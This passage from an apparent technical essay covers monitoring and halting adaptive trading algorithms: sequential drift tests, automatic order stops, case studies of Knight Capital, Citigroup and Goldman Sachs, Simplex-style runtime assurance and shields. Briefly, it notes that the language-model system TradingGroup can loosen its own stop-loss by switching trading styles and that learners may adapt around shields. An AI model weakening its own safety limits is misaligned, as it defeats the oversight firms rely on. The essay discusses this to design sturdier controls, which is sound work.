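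Sequential tests of this type treat evidence as money in a betting game. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and each day bets part of it that the learner has failed, at odds that are fair if the learner is healthy. In that case, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often or how long the monitor checks it.

A conformal test martingale is a game of this kind that needs no model of the data. It works in four steps.

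1. Give each new observation a strangeness score, such as the size of the forecast error.
2. Rank the score among all scores so far. The p-value is the share of scores at least as strange, with ties broken at random.
3. Multiply the capital by a function of p that averages 1 when p is uniform, for example 1.5 − p. A strange observation with p = 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4, and an ordinary one with p = 0.9 by 0.6.
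4. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches the threshold.

If the order of the observations carries no information, all p-values are equally likely and the game is fair. In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), the capital began to climb steeply soon after an abrupt change and reached about 10⁷⁰.

Changes that happen later are harder to detect quickly. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that observations from after the change join the pool that later ones are ranked against, so the new conditions gradually come to look normal. In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026), the standard method's detection delay grows at least in proportion to the time before the change. A monitor that has watched a healthy learner for five years may therefore take far longer to detect a failure than one that started last month. The paper offers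 a procedure whose delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change.

Volatile days cluster in market data, so the order of the data carries information even when the learner is healthy. A run of large forecast errors in a turbulent month can therefore win the bet, and the guarantee against false alarms no longer holds.

E-detectors deal with late changes by starting a new game every day. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) developed the general method. The monitor adds up the capital in all the games and raises an alarm when the total reaches A. While the learner is healthy, each day adds one new unit of capital, and the capital in the older games does not grow on average. The total therefore rises by at most one unit a day on average, so the mean time to a false alarm is at least A days.

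Qu and colleagues used an e-detector to decide when to retire a factor, with A set at 1,260 trading days, or five years. They measured a factor's health by the daily correlation between its ranking of about 500 shares and the returns that followed. This correlation is much less noisy than profit. For a good factor, its daily average is about 25% of its standard deviation, compared with 6% for the returns of a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.

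The e-detector took a median of 204 to 322 trading days to detect that a simulated factor had lost its edge, depending on how the edge faded. A CUSUM did about as well, but Qu and colleagues had to calibrate it by simulation first. Over ten simulated years, the e-detector wrongly retired at most 1.5% of healthy factors when the serial correlation was 0.2 or less, and 8.5% when it was 0.4.

On the real data, the detector made almost no difference to profit, as keeping every factor to the end changed the portfolio's Sharpe ratio by no more than 0.01. Some retirements were clearly mistakes. Factors that bet on short-term price reversals were retired after dipping just below the required edge, then recovered to more than twice that level. These factors were fixed rules, whereas a learner might also recover through retraining, which would make it harder to know when to retire it.

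Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, use sequential tests to check whether a firm's risk forecasts understate the average size of its worst losses. One of their tests allows for volatility clustering, but it assumes a particular model with fixed parameters, and a strategy that keeps changing may not satisfy that assumption. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) points out that simply multiplying the daily bets is not valid when forecasts look more than one period ahead and so overlap.

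*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether a model's expected error has risen too far above its normal level, rather than whether the data have changed at all, because a change in the data doesn't necessarily make forecasts worse. This suits a trading firm better, since markets change all the time.

### When the learner adapts before the alarm

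All of these methods can detect a failure only if it leaves a lasting trace, which a fast learner may remove. In *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026), Minato, Popineau and colleagues simulated return series modelled on four exchange-traded funds and changed the market's behaviour partway through. They monitored the errors of an adaptive random forest, an ensemble of decision trees that keeps learning and replaces outdated trees.

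A close relative of CUSUM detected none of the 1,080 changes when monitoring this adaptive forest, because the forest corrected its errors before the sum could reach the threshold. The same detector caught 932 when monitoring a single tree with no mechanism for adapting to drift. ADWIN, which compares averages and does not need a long run of errors, caught 1,063 when monitoring the same forest.

Larger failures can be harder to detect. In a separate experiment, Minato and colleagues found that a standard CUSUM caught 92% of changes that raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points, but only 4% of those that raised it by 50, because the bigger shock made the forest adapt faster.

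A missed alarm can do harm even if the learner has already recovered, because the learner is now trading on a relation that no validator has examined, and nobody at the firm knows this. The frozen copy described earlier should help detect such changes, because it cannot adapt to them. Minato and colleagues got 913 detections out of 1,080 with a forest that could not replace its trees.

The monitor's complete failure to detect the change in this experiment probably overstates the danger in trading, because the simulated models made no errors before the change, whereas a real price forecaster is wrong nearly half the time. On noisier data, from sensors that identify insects, the monitor instead raised too many alarms. The adaptive forest kept replacing trees needlessly, and each immature replacement caused a burst of errors. The monitor raised 86 alarms for one real change, compared with 7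 for the simple tree.

### What faster signals cost

Detecting a failing learner from its profit is slow because a strategy produces only one noisy return a day, and skill accounts for a tiny part of it. Measuring profit every minute does not help much, since splitting a day into more readings changes neither its total drift nor its total noise. A faster signal has to measure something that failure changes by a large amount relative to the noise, or something that gives many separate readings a day.

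Execution cost does both. In the earlier example, an order cost 0.10% more than the learner had forecast. Suppose the cost of an order has a standard deviation of 0.5%, and the learner places 20 such orders a day. A CUSUM on these costs, set to give one false alarm in ten years, detects the extra 0.10% after about 300 orders, or 15 trading days. Monitoring order counts can detect a failure even faster. For the looping execution algorithm mentioned earlier, a jump from ten orders a minute to 300 is about 90 standard deviations, if orders normally arrive independently. The monitor can detect the jump within the first minute, and chance alone would almost never cause one that large.

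But false alarms add up when a firm watches many signals. With 20 signals, each set to one false alarm in ten years, it should expect two a year. To limit the total to one in ten years, the firm must set each signal to one false alarm in 200 years. This raises the detection delay from 15 to 22 days for execution costs, and from 612 days to about 1,850, or more than seven years, for daily profit at a Sharpe ratio of 1. The stricter setting adds much more delay when a signal shows the failure less clearly. If a needless halt is expensive, the firm should therefore allot few of its allowed false alarms to profit and rely on the faster signals for early warning.

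These calculations count only the false alarms that arise by chance. Fast signals also react to real but irrelevant events, such as a burst of orders after a central-bank decision, and no formula predicts how often those will occur. In *What Changed?*, the detectors that monitored a model's errors had been calibrated to raise no false alarms on unchanging data, but they still signalled a need for retraining when the mix of inputs changed and the relation between inputs and outcomes did not. A detector that monitored only the inputs raised no false alarms but missed every change in that relation.

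## Connecting the alarm to the order flow

A monitor that counts orders can detect a looping algorithm within a minute, but the losses continue until someone or something stops the orders. If the monitor only displays an alarm, the firm relies on a person to notice, believe and act on it.

### Why some limits must act by themselves

The argument for letting a monitor stop orders by itself has two premises.

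Premise 1: Trading software can lose money faster than people can work out what is wrong with it.

Premise 2: If the monitor only informs people, the loss keeps growing until they respond, and nothing guarantees how soon they will.

Conclusion: A firm that wants to cap its losses needs some limits that stop orders without waiting for a person.

Premise 1 holds for only some faults. If the strategy with a 12% annual return loses its edge, a firm with $100 million in it gives up about $48,000 a day on average, so a risk committee can take a week to discuss it. But a router that keeps sending the same order can lose millions of dollars a minute.

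Staff don't have to understand a fault to press the kill button, which is an objection to premise 2. A firm should train them to stop the software first and investigate afterwards, but someone must still be watching, realise that the firm's own software is the cause, and have the authority to stop it. Knight Capital's staff took 45 minutes to do this in 2012, and a trader at Citigroup took 14 minutes in 2022.

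One drawback of automatic stops is that they also fire when nothing is wrong. People have information that the monitor lacks. For example, traders may know weeks ahead that an index will change its members on a certain Friday and that order rates will triple that afternoon.

A needless stop can also leave a firm with half of a trade. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) describes such a case at Citigroup's London trading firm, involving software that did not learn. In May 2018, a client asked the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move the holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff saw the rejected purchase first, split it, and got 2 million shares into the closing auction. They noticed the rejected sale only after the auction had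 closed. The unmatched purchase had pushed the share price up, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

These costs are a reason to automate only some limits. On average, an automatic stop is worthwhile if:

p × L × T > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the probability that the alarm is real, L is the loss per minute from a real fault, T is the number of minutes people would need to stop it themselves, and C is the cost of a needless stop.

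Suppose a needless stop costs $500,000. If a router fault loses $1 million a minute and staff would need ten minutes to stop it, an automatic stop saves money on average even when 95% of the alarms are false. For the strategy that has lost its edge, a two-day review costs about $95,000, so an automatic stop saves money on average only if more than 84% of the alarms are real. Alarms based on daily profit are far less reliable than that, so people should decide how to respond to them.

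The formula uses average losses, so it understates the case for stopping when a fault could bankrupt the firm. Some limits need hardly any judgement. For example, a router should never buy more shares than the customer ordered, whatever is happening in the market.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker-dealer that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the firm's accident to code it had stopped using nine years earlier.

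Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' parent orders into child orders and sent them to trading venues. It followed fixed rules and did not learn. One of its old functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in the router. In 2005 it moved the counting step to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

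In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. Knight intended the code to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the flag that had once activated it (a yes-or-no setting on each order). A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

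When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the retail orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously for every parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 executions per order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

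The average execution was for only about 100 shares, so a cap on the size of each child order would not have helped. Knight's price limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as these 212 had. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have exposed the fault almost immediately, and the SEC criticised Knight for not having such a check.

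### What Knight's monitor could not do

Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, displayed positions after trades were made. It showed senior staff a large position building up at the open, but it was not connected to the router and could not stop an order. It raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already to recognise a breach. When volume was high, PMON lagged and its reports became inaccurate.

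The position built up in an account where Knight temporarily held trades from several sources, including executions that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any control that could stop orders. By the end, the purchases and short sales totaled $6.65 billion, or about $148 million a minute. At an even pace, they would have passed the limit within the first second. Because the account mixed trades from different sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

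A hard stop at $2 million might have interrupted ordinary business too often, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds at that pace. The limit would have needed more timely figures than PMON's, which were late whenever volume was high. Counting orders as they leave the router avoids this delay. It also includes orders that have not yet executed, which Knight's position limits did not count.

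Knight already used automatic stops elsewhere. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

A fault message is useful as an alert only if it is someone's job to read it and respond. Knight's first warnings were 97 emails that an internal system sent to a group of staff between 8:01 a.m. and the start of trading at 9:30. The emails mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

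Once the trouble began, Knight relied mainly on its technology team to respond, and the team had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. They looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, and new orders now activated it there too.

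Going back to an earlier version is also the obvious response when a learner has learned something harmful. Knight's experience suggests stopping the orders first, because the old version may not work with today's settings and data. In 37 stocks, Knight's executions made up more than half of the trading volume, and prices moved by more than 10%. A learner that updated on those prices would have been training on the effects of its own fault, and the firm would have had to restore the parameters from before the accident as well as fix the code. Comparing the orders entering and leaving the router would work just as well with a learner, because the comparison does not depend on what the learner has learned.

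Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011, but mostly by listing them and confirming that they worked as intended. The review did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that PMON could not stop orders. When the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, SEC official Daniel Hawke said that brokers must ask what would happen if each component failed. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

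### Hard blocks and soft blocks

ESMA offers several tests of whether a pre-trade limit is a hard block. A limit that a trader or the trading desk can override is not a hard block, even if it stops the order at first and the override needs someone else's consent. Before changing the limit, the firm must review it thoroughly, and any change should involve the risk and compliance functions. Traders must also be unable to bypass the block by changing its settings or splitting a blocked order into pieces small enough to pass.

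A soft block has a lower threshold, so the warning comes before an order reaches the hard limit. ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks, and recommends that dismissing one require an active step, such as re-entering the order's details.

These definitions assume a trader who can read the warning. When a learner generates its own orders, there may be nobody at the screen, and if software dismisses the warning automatically, the soft block only creates a log entry. The firm can either hold the order until a person responds or release it and alert the monitoring staff. If it releases the order, only the hard blocks limit the loss until the staff act.

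### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading firm had both kinds of block when one of its traders mistyped an order. Nothing in the regulators' accounts suggests that the algorithm executing the order could learn. The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in British markets, later fined the firm about £62 million in total for failings in its trading controls.

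According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was unavailable and the software had substituted −1 for the price, so the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for the sale. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

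| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remained free to trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

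The hard blocks worked as designed, stopping every stock order worth more than $2 billion or larger than 200 million shares. But they applied to each stock separately, so a basket of 349 stocks could be worth almost $700 billion without breaching the $2 billion limit on any of them. The $196 billion that passed was more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and in May 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same control in London would have stopped the whole basket. A hard limit based on each stock's average daily trading volume would also have stopped it. The London firm applied that limit to orders sent directly to the market but not to those sent through its algorithms.

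For the rest of the basket, the firm relied on the trader to read a pop-up window that listed 711 warnings, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 warnings from hard blocks, which leaves 646 from soft blocks. The window offered two choices, "Cancel all" and "Override soft warnings", and the trader dismissed all 646 soft warnings with one click. One of them came from a soft block on the basket's total value, set at $100 million. Its message was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because the price feed was missing.

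A better list of warnings might not have been enough, because the trader then clicked "OK" on a second window that displayed the total of about $196 billion. Entering the details again, as ESMA suggested, would have helped only if the software had required the dollar value, since entering the number of units again would have repeated the mistake.

The people monitoring the firm's trading did not stop the orders either. The team responsible for watching the orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes earlier. Within seconds, the execution system generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders, which the covering desk did not escalate. As prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader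 had cancelled the basket.

The trader noticed an unexpected position at 09:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes. An index of European shares had fallen just over 4% within the first five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The loss was small for an order of this size largely because the algorithm spread the sales over the day and automatic controls suspended most of the orders. Neither safeguard required anyone to notice the mistake. A learner would not type a number into the wrong field, but a missing price could still make it calculate the wrong order size. A hard limit on an order's total value would catch both errors, as long as the limit did not depend on the missing price.

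### Why people dismiss warnings

In November 2020, a Citigroup trader on the same type of desk closed a pop-up warning about price limits and sent the orders anyway. The trader said this warning appeared often because of problems with market data and limit prices. This time the cause was a software update that had wrongly applied clients' price limits to the firm's own trades. The loss was minor, but the PRA's account shows how traders can get into the habit of dismissing frequent warnings.

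Three months earlier, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. ESMA expects firms to count how often each block triggers. The count would be more useful if firms also recorded how often and how quickly traders dismiss a soft block's warning. If traders dismiss nearly every warning within a second, the firm should assume they are not reading the warnings.

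Firms should also combine warnings that have the same cause. Citigroup's trader would have learned more from a single line with the basket's total value than from hundreds of lines about individual stocks. After the loss in 2018, the firm had decided that its monitoring screen needed to rank alerts by value. Until then, staff had worked through them in sequence, with no indication of which involved the most money.

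### Who may override a monitor

A monitor can stop the right orders and still fail if someone releases them. On 20 August 2013, a configuration error in a non-learning system at Goldman Sachs turned conditional options orders into live ones and priced them all at $1. The SEC (2015) found that Goldman sent about 16,000 mispriced orders to exchanges in less than an hour. Goldman's circuit breakers automatically shut off outgoing options orders when the message rate became too high, but an employee lifted several of them.

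The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) adds that the employee worked in "Mission Control", the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems. He believed he had the authority, and nobody objected. About 1.5 million options contracts traded within minutes of the open, and the exchanges later cancelled or repriced many of the trades. According to the SEC, Goldman had not properly circulated its policy on the circuit breakers, and the staff responsible for them did not fully understand it. The bank paid $7 million without admitting or denying the findings.

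Banning traders from overriding the monitor would not have prevented this, because the employee was on the monitoring side. The firm also needs a rule for lifting blocks. At a minimum, someone from the risk function, with no stake in the desk's profit, should first identify the cause of the alarm and approve the restart.

Stopping a learner should be much easier than restarting it, because a needless stop usually has a limited cost, while a mistaken restart exposes the firm to the original fault again. The firm can therefore let traders, risk staff and the monitor each stop new orders, provided it has a fallback for the positions still open.

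People can still use what they know to adjust the limits. If the risk function knows that order rates will triple on Friday afternoon, it can raise the learner's limit from 500 orders a minute to 1,500 until the market closes. A loop that sends several thousand orders a minute will still hit the new limit, whereas nothing would stop it if the limit were removed for the afternoon.

Temporary exceptions need an expiry date. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock after its price had moved by more than 5%. In March 2020, staff raised the threshold to 15% because the pandemic had made markets more volatile. Nobody reviewed the change until after the accident 26 months later.

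Firms also need to know who can change a limit in practice. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to a size limit in a system that quoted prices to clients. They did not know they needed approval and did not get it. Only 31 of the changes were increases, but the limit did not meet ESMA's test for a hard block.

Someone can also switch off a control by accident. In 2021, Citigroup's technology team disabled a check in its order router because another system already performed it. A software bug then disabled several other controls, including the one against duplicate orders. In May, the router sent orders for one stock at about 600 a second and generated more than a million before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed the problem first. Citigroup's risk staff had received no alerts because the control that should have sent them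 was off. To guard against this, a firm can regularly send each control a test order that it should block, using a connection that cannot reach the exchange, and raise an alarm if the order gets through.

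## What the monitor does when it intervenes

Blocking orders leaves the firm exposed to the risk in positions it already holds. Suppose a learner holds $100 million of a stock and has open orders to buy another $5 million when the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor can respond in five ways, from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Intervention | Effect | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller size | The learner trades on with smaller orders and a lower cap on its position | The same mistakes on a smaller scale |
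| No new positions | The learner may only reduce what it holds | The $100 million position, with a faulty learner in charge of selling it |
| Cancel open orders | The exchange removes the learner's unexecuted orders | The whole position, without any orders that would have reduced it |
| Hand over to a fallback | A simpler program manages the position | The position until the fallback sells it, and any faults in a program that rarely runs |
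| Sell everything | The monitor closes every position | The cost of selling, and the lost profit if the alarm was false |

If a share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%, a $100 million position in it typically gains or loses around $2 million a day, whether or not the learner is running. Cancelling orders is the right response to a fault like Knight Capital's, where the orders were the danger, but it does little about a large position that the learner should never have built.

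The best fallback depends on the fault. If the learner has got worse and its frozen copy has not, the firm can let the copy trade. If both have got worse, the firm needs a program that does not rely on forecasts, such as one that sells a fixed number of shares every hour.

### Simplex and runtime assurance

Control engineers have long paired a complex program with a simple substitute. Their standard design, the Simplex architecture, follows a principle that Sha (2001), in *Using simplicity to control complexity*, proposed for making complex software more robust. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts:

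- A high-performance controller, which may be complex and adaptive, normally runs the system. It doesn't have to guarantee safety.
- A high-assurance controller keeps the system safe, possibly at the cost of performance.
- A decision module checks the system's state and each action that the first controller proposes, and switches to the second if the action is unsafe.

Engineers have used this design in pacemakers, avionics and a fleet of remote-controlled cars, according to *S3A* (2012).

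The decision module must switch while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety limit now, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep it that way from then on. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, so its state is admissible, but it cannot stop in time. If a car can brake at a constant rate a and is a distance d from the wall, its speed v is recoverable only if:

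v ≤ √(2ad)

A vehicle whose brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second can stop within 100 metres only if it is travelling at 40 metres per second or less.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one way to make this check. The decision module calculates what would happen if the complex controller ran the system for one more interval and the simple one then took over for good. If the system would leave the admissible states in that case, the simple controller takes over immediately.

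Runtime assurance is the wider family of designs that check a controller's actions during operation and change the unsafe ones. One example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters. It predicts the path of an automatic recovery, in which the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up, and it takes control if that path would come too close to the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn, and his aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

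These designs suit a learner because the check does not depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when that controller changes. But the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the guarantee no longer holds if the simple controller or the decision module fails.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proposes checks during operation instead of a proof in advance that the simple controller is safe. If a new recovery plan fails its check, the system can follow the last plan that passed, as Hobbs and colleagues explain. A trading monitor could likewise keep a checked plan for selling the firm's positions, though an hour-old plan may be useless once buyers have left the market.

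Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding runtime assurance if a simple controller can do the job by itself. Similarly, a trading firm may not need its learner if the fallback earns nearly as much.

### Shielding

In reinforcement learning, a filter of this kind is called a shield. The learner proposes an action, and if the action is forbidden, the shield replaces it with a permitted one. Some filters choose the permitted action closest to the proposal. Suppose a firm caps a position at $40 million, and a learner holding $30 million proposes to buy another $20 million. A hard block would reject the whole order, but this kind of filter would cut it to $10 million. A proposal to sell would pass unchanged.

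The main alternative is reward shaping, in which designers subtract a penalty from the learner's reward when it takes risks they want to discourage. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the right penalty is hard to choose and does not guarantee safety in operation. A shield enforces its limits, but a learner trained behind one may adapt to it.

Some language-model trading systems already have similar filters. Hua and colleagues describe a filter that applies exposure budgets, cooldown periods and limits on slippage (the gap between the expected price and the actual one) before it releases an order. They warn that strict filters may also block useful outputs.

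The learner must not be able to change its own shield. *TradingGroup* (Tian, Salim and Xue, 2025) describes a language-model system that automatically sells a position once its loss reaches a certain multiple of recent volatility. The multiple depends on the trading style, which the system chooses itself, so it can loosen its own stop-loss by switching styles.

### Stopping without a safe place to stop

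Trading systems often have no safe fallback like those available to vehicles. A car can stop, a helicopter can land, and engineers may give a fixed-wing aircraft, which has to keep flying, a safe circle to fly. If a trading system's learner stops, its position remains and keeps gaining or losing with the market. The closest equivalent to a safe circle is a hedge, an opposite position in something similar. A hedge reduces the risk without removing it, and someone may have to keep adjusting it.

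Selling removes the market risk, but the sale itself pushes the price down. A common estimate of the cost is the square-root rule:

cost as a share of the position's value = σ × √(Q / V)

Here σ is the share's daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily returns), Q is the value of the position, and V is the value of the share's daily trading. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) counts the rule among the most robust regularities found in markets in the last 30 years. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024) supports it with eight years of data covering every trading account in all liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The rule may be less reliable for illiquid shares or when buyers have left the market.

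| | Calm market | Stressed market |
|---|---|---|
| Position | $100 million | $100 million |
| Daily trading volume | $1 billion | $250 million |
| Position as a share of daily volume | 10% | 40% |
| Daily volatility | 2% | 6% |
| Cost of selling | 0.63%, or about $0.6 million | 3.8%, or about $3.8 million |

Selling costs six times as much in the stressed market because tripling the volatility triples the cost and cutting the volume to a quarter doubles it. The dollar amounts are rough because the calculation leaves out the rule's constant, which is around one, and does not account for the first shares selling at better prices than the last. Neither omission changes the ratio of six if the constant is the same in both markets.

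The same rule can define a recoverable position. Suppose the firm will pay up to $1 million to close a position. It can then hold about $136 million in the calm market, but only about $41 million in the stressed market. The $100 million position is within the limit today, but if the market becomes stressed, the firm will not be able to close it for $1 million. The monitor should therefore test positions against stressed volatility and volume as well as today's.

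Even then, the firm has only an estimate, because prices can jump overnight, an exchange can halt trading, and many firms may sell at once.

A stop-loss that scales with volatility, as in *TradingGroup*, can make a firm sell at a worse time. If it triggers at a loss of twice the daily volatility, a rise in volatility from 2% to 6% moves the trigger from 4% to 12%. The firm then waits for a larger loss before selling, while selling becomes more expensive.

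### Why the monitor must act early

The F-16 system acts as late as it safely can. To set its timing, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and start the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers then aimed for a recovery that begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Waiting does the aircraft little harm as long as it still has room to pull up, but selling may cost a trading firm six times as much if it waits.

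Suppose that selling costs 1 unit now and k units if the firm waits for conclusive evidence. If it sells now and the alarm is false, it pays another unit to buy the position back. If it waits, it pays k if the alarm is real and nothing if it is false. With p as the probability that the alarm is real, selling now is cheaper on average if:

1 + (1 − p) < p × k, which means p > 2 / (k + 1)

If the cost of selling will not change, k is 1 and the firm should wait until it is certain. If k is 6, the firm should sell as soon as the probability exceeds 29%. The monitor must therefore act before liquidity disappears, which means acting on weaker evidence.

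The threshold depends on how likely liquidity is to disappear. The 29% figure assumes that it certainly will while the firm waits. If the chance is one in five, the average k is 2 and the threshold rises to 67%. The calculation also leaves out the faulty learner's losses during the wait, which are another reason to act early.

A monitor that acts on weaker evidence raises more false alarms, so its first response should usually be partial. Under the square-root rule, selling half the position costs about $220,000 in the calm market, or 35% of the cost of selling all of it. *Liquidity Regimes and Optimal Dynamic Asset Allocation* (Collin-Dufresne, Daniel and Saǧlam, 2018) models an investor whose expected returns, volatility and trading costs switch between regimes. In that model, the best policy is also to trade only part of the way towards a target portfolio.

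### When stop-loss rules help

Most of the evidence on automatic selling comes from stop-loss rules on shares, indices and fixed strategies, which do not learn. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, analysed a rule that moves a portfolio into a safe asset when its recent return falls below a threshold, and moves it back after one sufficiently good period. They measured the rule's value by how much it changes the expected return:

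stopping premium = share of time out × (safe return − portfolio's average return while out)

If returns follow a random walk, past losses do not help predict future returns, and the premium is always negative. For the strategy that earns 12% a year above cash, a rule that keeps it out of the market 10% of the time costs 1.2% a year. The rule also loses money if returns tend to reverse, because it sells before the recovery.

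A stop-loss can help when returns have momentum, meaning that losses tend to follow losses. Kaminski and Lo showed that, in a simple model of momentum, a reasonable rule adds value if the correlation between successive returns is at least as large as the Sharpe ratio over the same interval. For a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, the monthly correlation would have to be at least 0.29, a demanding condition.

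Their model of a market that switches between good and bad regimes is closer to the case of a failing learner. A stop-loss raises the expected return only if a large enough share of the time out falls in the bad regime. That share must exceed:

(good return − safe return) / (good return − bad return)

Suppose a healthy learner beats cash by 12% a year and a broken one trails it by 12%. Stopping the learner will lower the expected return unless the learner is broken for at least half of the time it is stopped. If a broken learner matches cash, the required share rises to 100%, and stopping it cannot raise the expected return. The firm may still want to stop it, because it is taking risk for no extra return.

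Kaminski and Lo also tested stop-losses on S&P 500 futures from 1993 to 2011, moving into US Treasury-note futures after losses. Rules that operated over a few days mostly reduced returns, while those that operated over months could raise them. One version added 1.5% to the return. These results exclude trading costs.

*Stop-loss strategies with serial correlation, regime switching, and transaction costs* accounts for transaction costs and finds that tight stop-losses on individual US stocks did worse than buying and holding. Some rules reduced downside risk, but only slightly. Dai (2021) is more favourable, finding that stop-losses on US stocks had lower average returns than an optimised benchmark but reduced risk, especially in falling markets. Research Affiliates' *Stop the Losses!* (2025) describes a similar tradeoff in systematic strategies, with smaller drawdowns but lower risk-adjusted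 returns.

Vogel (2016) quotes a study in which a 10% stop-loss cut a momentum strategy's worst monthly loss between 1926 and 2013 from about 50% to 11% and more than doubled its Sharpe ratio. Momentum strategies buy shares that have recently risen and sell those that have fallen. The improvement in the Sharpe ratio is better evidence that the rule worked, because the worst month is a single observation.

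The right stop-loss for a learning system can change over time. If the system switches from following trends to betting on reversals, a stop-loss that was useful becomes costly. Tests of language-model agents are often a poor guide to that cost. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that simulated or carried out such systems' trades, and only 47 reported explicit transaction costs.

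### When the intervention does the damage

A needless halt makes the firm miss trades, and it can also lead people to switch the monitor off. During development of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. A trading firm can make false alarms less disruptive by trading smaller amounts when an alarm is weak, instead of halting.

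An intervention can also increase risk if it closes one leg of a hedge and leaves the other open. Suppose a learner holds $100 million of one bank's shares and has sold short $100 million of another's. Each share has a daily volatility of 2%, and the correlation between them is 0.9, so the pair's daily standard deviation is about $0.9 million. If the monitor sells the first position and leaves the second, the standard deviation rises to $2 million, even though the firm's gross exposure has halved.

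*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that giving each component its own Simplex controller does not make the whole system safe, because the components interact. For the same reason, the trading monitor should calculate the risk of the combined position before it acts. If it bans new positions, it should still allow orders that complete a hedge. The F-16 system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, and a trading monitor may need a similar exception for half-finished trades.

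An automatic intervention based on bad data can cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. The F-16's designers had to make sure that a navigation failure would not cause the aircraft to roll upside down and pull into the ground. Similarly, a monitor with a wrong record of the firm's positions could sell shares that the firm does not own. Cancelling orders and blocking new ones does not require an accurate record of positions, so the monitor should do only that when its data are in doubt and leave any selling to people.

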